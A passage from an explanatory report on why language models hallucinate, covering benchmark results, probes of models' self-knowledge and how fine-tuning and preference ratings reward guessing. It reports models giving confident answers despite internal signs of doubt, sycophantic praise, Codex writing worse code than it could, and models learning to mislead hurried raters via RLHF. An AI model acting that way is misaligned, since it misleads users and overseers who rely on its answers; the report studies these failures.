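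Neither comparison varies size alone, since companies also differ in their training data and post-training. These differences make the contrast between accuracy and guess rate more informative, because accuracy rises with size despite them, while they are large enough to hide any effect of size on the guess rate. Two models from one company, presumably with similar post-training, had nearly the same guess rate.

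### A year of new models on the original test

Artificial Analysis used AA-Omniscience v1 from November 2025 until October 2026. The words in brackets below are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The error share can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model, tested on v1 | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
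| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50% | 15% | 8% |

Gemini 3 Pro came out within days of the test. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it beat Grok 4, until then the most accurate model, by 14 points. That would put its accuracy at 53%, while a later ranking by Artificial Analysis has 56%, so differences of two or three points in this table mean little. Even at 56%, Gemini 3 Pro gave about as many wrong answers as Grok 4. It answered many more questions correctly, but it guessed wrong on 88% of the rest, compared with 64% for Grok 4.

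Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), changed in the other direction. Its accuracy was almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, but its guess rate was 50%, and the error share fell from 39% to 23%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the next model, released in September, had an accuracy of 50% and a guess rate of 15%, so only about 8% of its responses were wrong. In ten months, Google's leading model became slightly less accurate but made about a fifth as many errors. If ignorance were the only cause of hallucination, errors should have increased.

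OpenAI's models fit the case for scale better. Artificial Analysis recorded 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5, 18 points more than for GPT-5. The guess rate rose slightly, to 86%, so the error share fell from 49% to 37% entirely because accuracy improved. GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the share of questions without a correct answer fell from 61% to 37%, and the guess rate fell from 81% to 51%. Each fell by a little under two fifths, so greater knowledge and less frequent guessing contributed about equally to the drop in errors from 49% to 19%.

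Accuracy and the guess rate also improved together in a cheaper OpenAI model. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) records an 8-point gain in accuracy and a fall in the guess rate from 60% to 54%. Combined with the newer model's net score of 42, these figures imply that the error share fell from about 27% to 20%.

Unlike the guess rate, the highest accuracy changed slowly, rising from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 63% for GPT-6 Astra in about ten months on the same questions. At that pace, it would take years for gains in knowledge alone to match the improvement Google made between two releases.

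### The revised test and the newest models

For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the easiest questions, removed those it had made public, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average.

One model's guess rate changed much more than that. Gemini 4 Argon (high) went from 15% on v1 to 4% on v1.1, although its accuracy was only 2 points lower. GPT-6 Astra (max) went from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may partly explain Argon's drop, since they affect the rate most for a model with few real errors. Whatever the cause, the drop doesn't show that Argon improved.

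In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the highest net score on v1.1, with an accuracy of 58% and a guess rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at that time, which Artificial Analysis lists as 68%, with a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus error share, so Fable 5.1's error share must be about 22%. Dividing that by the 32% of questions it did not answer correctly gives a guess rate of about 69%. For Claude Opus 5.5, Artificial Analysis reports a net score of 48 and a guess rate of 50%, which imply an accuracy of about 65%.

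| Model, tested on v1.1 | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Among these four models, the more accurate ones also have higher error shares. On 1,000 such questions, Fable 5.1 would give about 680 correct answers and 220 wrong ones, and Carbon 580 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. If Fable 5.1 kept giving wrong answers to the same share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, its accuracy would have to reach about 93% before it made as few errors as Carbon.

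The newer models released in November showed no clear fall in guessing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. At maximum effort, its guess rate was 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a guess rate of 55%. If GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on v1.1 was 63%, as it was on v1, GPT-6.2 Astra's higher guess rate means it would need an accuracy of nearly 69% to keep the number of errors the same.

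The most knowledgeable models of late 2026 still give a wrong answer to more than half of the questions they don't get right, even in a test where they are instructed to admit ignorance. Carbon is nearly as knowledgeable and rarely does this.

### Accuracy also depends on willingness to answer

Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so accuracy depends on both a model's knowledge and how often it attempts an answer. Allowing for this slightly favours the cautious models in the comparison.

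On v1, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 550 of every 1,000 questions correctly and about 225 incorrectly, while Gemini 4 Argon answered 500 correctly and 75 incorrectly. Argon may have less knowledge, but the figures would be the same if it had the same knowledge and withheld its 200 least certain answers, of which 50 would have been right and 150 wrong. Withholding answers that are right only a quarter of the time is sensible for most purposes, but it would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points here.

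Fable 5.1 gives about 274 more definite answers per 1,000 questions than Carbon, with 100 of them right. Some of those 100 must reflect better knowledge, since blind guesses at dates and names rarely succeed. Others may be low-confidence guesses on questions where Carbon would have abstained. To separate knowledge from guessing, a tester would have to make both models answer every question, or make both abstain below the same level of confidence.

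The trade-off was much more favourable from Argon to Carbon. Per 1,000 questions, Carbon got 100 more right and about 25 more wrong, so four out of five of its additional answers were correct. Its guess rate still nearly tripled, which shows that guess rate alone can mislead, as accuracy alone can.

How much an error matters depends on the user. GPT-6 Astra and Argon had almost the same net score on v1, at 43 and 42. GPT-6 Astra is right 13 points more often, so a user who checks every answer anyway might prefer it. There is good reason to prefer Argon if the user will act on the answer without checking it.

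### What web search changes

AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, but many people now use chatbots that can search the web. Search can reduce the first factor in the formula by supplying in seconds a fact that a larger model might never learn.

Fan and colleagues tested models on HalluHard with and without web search. Search cut the share of unsupported claims from about 60% to about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested. The share was about 38% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search.

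After search was added, models seldom cited sources that did not exist. Their more common error was citing a real source for a claim it did not support. For example, a model may have read only the search engine's short extract of a paper and filled in the details from memory. Search lets models read information instead of recalling it, but they also make mistakes when reading.

A model also has to recognise that it needs to search and know what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly meant the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. A model that does not know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and confidently give an answer about the wrong thing. Knowledge stored in the model therefore remains useful, which is another advantage of size.

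An overconfident model may answer from memory when it should search. Jackson and colleagues expect models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have little knowledge but seldom guess, to suit systems with search tools, because they can use the tools for questions they cannot answer from memory. This seems reasonable, but AA-Omniscience does not test it.

A model that is given a document only has to read it, not search for information or recall it. Vectara, which sells search software to businesses, tests how accurately models do this by asking them to summarise articles and checking for statements that the article does not support. On the harder version introduced in late 2025, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an error rate of 3.3%, while the far larger and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Several other leading reasoning models exceeded 10%. Knowing more does not obviously help with this task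 and could hurt, because a model that knows more about a subject can add more that is not in the article. Vectara counts even true additions as errors, so the result does not contradict the finding that larger models recall more facts, but it does show that greater size has not stopped models from misreporting what they read.

Developers' own measurements show much lower error rates in ordinary conversations. OpenAI ran its models on typical ChatGPT prompts with web search and found at least one major factual error in 22% of responses from o3 and 4.8% from GPT-5 with reasoning. The difference from HalluHard's 30% comes mostly from what the testers asked. HalluHard used obscure subjects and required a citation for each factual claim, whereas OpenAI used everyday requests and counted only major errors. The low figure is good evidence that capable models with a search tool are usually right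 about ordinary matters. It cannot show how these models behave on the questions they fail, because OpenAI's measure does not count abstentions.

### Old failures on new models

Tests like these follow a few models at a time. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about how language models behave, using 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in the effect against release date and compared the effect the trend predicted for September 2026 with the original one. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

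By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted, and 3 had grown stronger. Many of the expired findings were failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, getting arithmetic wrong in unusual number bases, and overlooking facts in the middle of a long document.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that they rarely made up a reference. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on Queen and Zou's paper, Turner (2026) interprets the results as putting the leading models' rate of invented references at or near zero.

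This fits Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that invented references come from models that store titles poorly. If so, errors about facts that are rare in the training data should be harder to eliminate. Queen and Zou's results fit this too, since hallucinations about niche subjects and invented names of software packages had both declined but not disappeared.

But the trend follows release date, not size. Newer models are often larger, but they have also had different post-training, and some may have learned to leave out a reference when unsure of it. Leaving out a reference lowers the count of invented references just as much as remembering the right title does. The result shows that developers can nearly eliminate a notorious hallucination, but not how much of the improvement came from scale.

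Eleven of the other findings concerned deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which have little to do with knowledge. Six of those findings no longer held. For instance, models had become less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. But their praise followed the user's stated preference more closely than before. More knowledge would not be expected to stop a model from praising a poem because the user likes it, since the model isn't missing any fact.

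In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, including bioRxiv and PubMed Central, and found that references to works that do not exist rose sharply after researchers widely adopted language models. Yin's estimate, which is meant to be conservative, is 146,932 such references in 2025 alone.

The two results are compatible. Yin's count ends in 2025, and researchers who published that year used whatever models they had when they were writing, often older or cheaper ones than the newest that Queen and Zou tested. Yin also counts false references, while Queen and Zou measure the rate at which models invent them. If researchers took 10 million references from chatbots in a year without checking them, a model that invented only 1.5% would produce 150,000 false ones. The total can therefore rise while the rate falls,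 as long as use grows faster than the models improve.

The estimated number of false references in 2025 equals only 0.13% of the 111 million references in the collection, but the share for that year is higher because the collection also covers other years. The false references are spread thinly across many papers but are more concentrated in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams and early-career authors. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals' checks caught only a fraction of them.

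## Whether models can tell what they do not know

Changing the rewards can teach a model to abstain at the right moments only if it has some internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it cannot. Without such a signal, guessing reflects a lack of ability, and rewarding abstention would suppress right answers along with wrong ones. If the model has a usable signal but still fails to abstain selectively, the failure needs another explanation, such as training that rewards guesses.

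### A criterion from code-writing models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes the code-writing model Codex, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to distinguish incompetence from other failures. They call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. Codex met this test when its prompt contained subtle bugs. It wrote worse code than it was capable of writing, even when told to write correct code, and the gap grew with model size.

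"Capable" includes latent abilities, meaning those researchers can bring out by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or altering the model's internals, without adding anything new.

For hallucination, A is abstaining and B is guessing. Any chatbot can write "I don't know", so the criterion depends on whether it can tell the questions it can answer from those it can't. It also requires that the user would prefer an abstention, which is not true of someone who wants a best guess in a pub quiz. It doesn't require any intention to deceive. Chen and colleagues also admit that their definition has problems. One that matters here is that a model may be able to tell the questions apart only to some degree.

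Researchers usually use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well a confidence signal separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that the signal shows more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1.

### Stated probabilities

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), an early study from Anthropic, tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model too rarely chose that option, which is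 the closest thing to abstaining that a multiple-choice test allows.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. Without examples in the prompt, the model usually gave "true" a probability near 50%. With 20 examples, the probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and answers the model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

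The researchers also trained models to predict, before writing anything, whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and fine-tuned the model to predict what share would be right. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. A model could do well by learning which questions are hard in general, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's, which suggests that the predictions at least partly reflect the model's own abilities.

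These results are for base models, and post-training can distort the probabilities. Asking a chatbot whether it knows something is also unreliable, because its reply is generated like any other text and need not match what it can recall. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered that it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. On another question, the same model abstained when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

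### Agreement among repeated answers

Chatbots normally choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that has memorised someone's birthday will give the date nearly every time, while one that has never seen it will spread its guesses over the calendar, and any two guesses will match about once in 365 tries. Disagreement between answers is therefore a sign of ignorance that anyone can measure without access to the model's internals.

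Kadavath and colleagues found that a model was better at judging whether its answer was correct when it first saw five of its own answers to the same question. Its judgement improved on all the short-answer tasks, but less on code and mathematical word problems.

The method works best when there is only one right answer. When asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model may give a different correct answer each time. More seriously, a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer in every sample.

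### Classifiers trained on internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a small classifier on these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. On trivia questions, the classifiers scored 0.76 to 0.77 when they read the numbers at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On mathematics, they scored 0.72 before the answer and 0.92 to 0.95 at the answer.

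Some signs of an error are available in these models before they answer, but much of the information appears only once they have produced an answer. By then, a chatbot that displays its reply as it writes has already shown the user something false. A reasoning model can in principle check a draft before it replies.

Orgad and colleagues also found cases in which a model's internal activity pointed to the correct answer while the model consistently wrote a wrong one. *HACK* (2025) provokes similar errors by changing the prompt, for instance with a preamble about two students revising for a general knowledge test. The model has the relevant fact in these cases, so missing knowledge cannot be the cause.

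Classifiers that Orgad and colleagues trained on one task worked on others that needed a similar skill, such as recalling facts, but elsewhere did no better than the model's own word probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor also transferred poorly. When trained only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.61 on completing passages from stories and 0.69 on writing Python functions. Adding those tasks to the training raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.88. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on many datasets at once generalised well enough to suggest a shared internal representation of truth. By Chen and colleagues' standard, a signal that takes some extra training to bring out still counts, but it is less useful in a product, where users will raise topics that the training did not cover.

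### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so researchers have to change a signal and observe the result to show that it affects behaviour. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this with Google's small Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They looked for internal features that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot, and found some that worked across basketball players, films, songs and cities. One feature responds to *12 Angry Men* and another to the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

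The researchers found these features in the base model, then altered them in the chat version. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model made it abstain on almost every question, and could make it abstain even about a famous player. Removing the feature made it abstain much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to make up facts about an invented player, Wilson Brown. Pretraining seems to have produced a signal for unfamiliar names, which post-training then connected to abstaining.

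Ferrando and colleagues also examined questions that a chat model had answered instead of declining. They measured a feature associated with uncertainty before the answer began, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This is fairly direct evidence of a model guessing despite a sign of doubt, although the feature ranked a right answer as more uncertain than a wrong one in more than a quarter of comparisons.

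Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, or group of connected features, is on by default and pushes the model to respond that it has too little information to answer. If a question names a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this circuit and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin does not activate them strongly enough, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

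The same thing can happen without any intervention if a name is only half familiar. The name activates the "known entity" features, which suppress the default "can't answer" response. Since the model lacks the particular fact, it produces whatever best fits the little it associates with the name. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Claude named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. The features for a known answer were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model abstain. It also abstained, with no intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

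The model in this case has a signal and acts on it, but the signal measures whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has the fact. This could explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' tests abstained more readily on invented works than on obscure real ones. The account is still partial, and it covers one small and now old model. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

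Fame alone does not predict errors either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested newer models on questions that offered a right and a wrong scientist, and measured fame by the length, page views and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply favoured famous names. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 14% otherwise. The most famous names may cause fairly few errors because models have learned a lot about them, in which case the risk would be greatest for moderately famous names.

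*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that uses familiarity to decide when to abstain will decline to answer more often when asked about obscure people and places, and so serve some users worse than others.

### Misconceptions that leave no doubt to detect

All these signals depend on the model's internal state differing when it is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that for some errors it hardly differs. They gave two small open-weight models 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the path by which information about the named subject reaches the answer. If the output changed a lot, they attributed the error to an association with the subject, as with "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's name. If the output changed little,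 they classed the answer as an unsupported guess, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of a Brenda Johnston the model knows nothing about.

In LLaMA-3-8B, 16% of the errors came from associations. Classifiers using the model's internal activity separated unsupported guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69 for errors of association. The probability the model assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of 0.86 for unsupported guesses and 0.49, about chance, for errors of association. Comparing repeated samples did not solve the problem either. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

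They then fine-tuned the model to abstain, which comes close to applying Chen and colleagues' criterion directly. After training on 1,000 unsupported guesses and 1,000 correct answers, it abstained on 82% of new questions where it would have made an unsupported guess. When trained on errors of association instead, it abstained on only 33% of new questions where it would have made that kind of error. By the criterion, this model's unsupported guesses are mostly a failure to use an ability it has, while its errors of association look like incompetence.

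The division is imperfect, because the model that learned to abstain on 82% of unsupported guesses also declined 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly. The experiment used small models and fill-in-the-blank prompts, and many of the subjects were obscure. Errors of association made up nearly three in ten errors on popular subjects, but only about one in a hundred on the least popular. People ask about popular subjects more, so errors that show no sign of uncertainty may make up more than 16% of the errors users see.

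### Checking a fact and producing it

A model that cannot produce a fact may still recognise it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open-weight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. After each round of training, they asked the models to supply the answer (generation) and, separately, to accept the true answer and reject a false one (verification). In every model, verification developed before generation. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

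GPT-5.4 shows the same gap on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

This suggests that a model could catch many of its own errors by checking its answers. Suppose it answers questions about 100 games, gets 50 right, and then withholds every answer it judges false. If it judged its own answers as well as it judged the researchers', it would keep 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones and abstain on the other 54. Its guess rate would fall from 100% to 10%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because Kadavath and colleagues found that models have more trouble judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. A model already finds its own wrong scores plausible.

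With higher reasoning effort, OpenAI's models accepted more proposed answers, both true and false, and the gap remained. When facts change, a model's verification can also lag behind the answers it produces. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

### A measure of epistemic honesty

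The studies of internal activity mostly used small models, because researchers can't inspect the internal activity of most commercial ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested the behaviour of 14 models, including recent commercial ones, with reasoning turned off. Their 3,000 questions fall into four equal groups: invented people and things, events after the model's training data end, very obscure true facts, and values blacked out of a supplied document. Their score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, runs from 0 to 1. How often the model abstains or hedges counts for 30% of the score, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer counts for 45%, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives a definite answer counts for 25%.

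Honesty scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. When the researchers put the missing values back into the documents, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, so the low scores were not simply due to poor reading. GPT-5.4-mini got every question right in that test despite an overall honesty score of 0.41. With the values blacked out, the models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time. They evidently detect gaps in a document much more easily than gaps in their own knowledge.

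GPT-5.4-mini declined to answer only 28% of the 3,000 questions, the second-lowest rate, yet its stated confidence was the second-closest match to its accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect of a model that can partly tell what it does not know but answers anyway. Some models also abstain more when a question states a penalty for errors, which again suggests a signal they do not always use. But GPT-5.4-mini's stated confidence was still off by an average of 37 percentage points, so much of its guessing may reflect overconfidence.

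Şenol and colleagues could compare four newer models with older ones from the same families. All four newer models scored higher, by an average of 0.052, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.125), and with only four pairs it could not have been. If newness made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either model, so there would be 16 equally likely patterns. Two of them, all four pairs favouring the newer model or all four favouring the older, are as extreme as the observed result, so p cannot be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. Even if every pair favoured the newer model, the researchers would have needed at least six pairs to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

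The result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that newer models are more honest about what they don't know. There is also some doubt about the labels, because the automated grader agreed only moderately with human coders and missed many abstentions and hedges. In the sample that people checked, these misses lowered the first component of the score by about 0.14 on average. They may distort comparisons within a model family less, if the grader makes similar mistakes on related models.

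### Whether self-knowledge improves with size

Base models generally get better at telling what they know as they get larger. Kadavath and colleagues found that, from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, models generally became better calibrated and better at judging proposed answers and predicting their success on unfamiliar tasks. Their ability to judge answers also improved relative to their ability to produce them. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, larger models remained better at verifying old facts as they learned new ones. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had wider gaps between generation and verification than the large ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest, abstained on most questions about poorly documented facts but did not abstain when the researchers asked it to verify an answer.

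Better self-knowledge should make it easier for large models to abstain at the right moments, but guess rates on AA-Omniscience do not fall consistently with size. Either large models do not use their better self-knowledge, or it is less reliable on these questions. Data from Cheang and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. For the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unsupported guesses and 1% were errors of association, compared with 34% and 14% for the most popular. If learning more about a subject has the same effect as choosing a more popular one, a larger model will make fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them will be errors of association, which it cannot detect.

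## How fine-tuning and human ratings encourage guessing

Base models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly, yet chatbots often answer when they should abstain. Post-training turns a base model into a chatbot, and either of its first two steps, fine-tuning on sample answers or learning from people's ratings, could teach the model to answer when it lacks the facts.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

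The people or language models that write sample answers for fine-tuning draw on their own knowledge, which the model being trained may lack. For example, the sample answer to a question about where Benedict is might be "Hubbard County", when the model's own guesses are Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others conjectured that such examples teach the fact but may also teach the model to name a specific place when it lacks the information.

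Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, varying the examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on new questions.

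The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all the unknown facts, and its accuracy had fallen roughly in proportion to their number. When every training example was unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8%. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

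Fine-tuning on unknown facts also made the model worse at kinds of questions that were absent from the training set. For example, learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" made it worse at answering "Who founded Y?". Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

These models never abstained, so their guess rate was 100% throughout, and all the additional errors came from lower accuracy. The experiment shows that fine-tuning made a model worse at using facts it already had, not that it made the model more willing to guess.

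A smaller experiment in the same paper does bear on guessing. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown facts and changed the answers for that half to "I don't know", leaving the questions and all other answers the same. At the peak, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The retrained model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all questions, that is about 36% correct, 22% wrong and 41% abstentions. Accuracy therefore fell by about 7 points, while the guess rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly) fell from 100% to about 35%.

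### Forgetting or learning to guess

A later paper by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), reproduced the effect in newer models but explains most of the lost accuracy differently. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

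The team then taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while codes cut it by no more than 4. This gap is evidence against the explanation that the model was learning a general habit of answering without support, which should have made both kinds equally damaging, since the model knew nothing about either. With 10,000 facts, names that mixed the two styles caused an intermediate amount of forgetting, and the more the model's internal representation of a name resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot.

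Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also nudges the model towards "Greece" when it processes a similar name, such as Milan. They largely prevented this by penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. A smaller version of the problem appeared with a realistic set of 15,000 instructions, where accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below the base model's.

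Kaplan and colleagues provide strong evidence about forgetting, but they do not show how fine-tuning affects a model's responses to questions it could never answer. They count only wrong answers to questions the model previously got right, and they do not measure how often it declines to answer.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) estimate how often ordinary training answers contain facts the model doesn't reliably know. They split answers from volunteer-written conversations into separate claims. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. About 79% of the factual claims passed as known, so the model could not reliably recall roughly one in five.

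The researchers then made three training sets with the same prompts. Each set had 302 abstentions and rewritten versions of the same 1,777 answers. The sets differed only in which factual claims the answers kept. Afterwards, the researchers asked each model for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages.

| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Abstentions, out of 500 | Claims that Wikipedia supports, when the model answers |
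|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of abstentions, but only one abstained often, probably because its training set followed a consistent rule, with answers where the model had the facts and abstentions where it did not. The other two training sets also included many definite statements of facts the model lacked. This fits a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

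The experiment covers one small model, and the answers in the first training set contained more claims on average, a difference Becker and colleagues could not control. The cautious model was also less informative, writing 2,679 supported claims in the biographies, compared with 4,268 for the model trained on an even mix.

A larger model has already learned more of the facts in any set of training answers, so scale should reduce this problem. Developers can also reduce it by limiting fine-tuning examples to what the model learned in pretraining, which Gekhman and colleagues note Meta tried to do for Llama 3.

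### How ratings become a reward

The ratings that follow fine-tuning are usually comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People are too slow and expensive to rate every answer during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, r. In the usual method, the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

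P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers answer A. If A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more frequent. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to favour the preferred answer in each pair.

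No step in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an answer's correctness, the approval it gets from a person with limited time, and the reward model's imitation of that approval. Developers want correct answers but train on the reward model's scores. Earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite found that hurried raters miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The reward model learns to favor the same answers because it is trained to imitate raters' approval.

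Human ratings can encourage guessing when raters don't check every fact. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an obscure date correctly, and raters approve every right answer and 60% of the wrong ones. They would then approve the guess 64% of the time (10% + 90% × 60%). Raters would have to approve "I don't know" at least as often for it to score as well, which seems unlikely when the other answer gives a date and some convincing detail. If the raters looked up every date, they would approve the guess only 10% of the time.

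### Confidence after preference training

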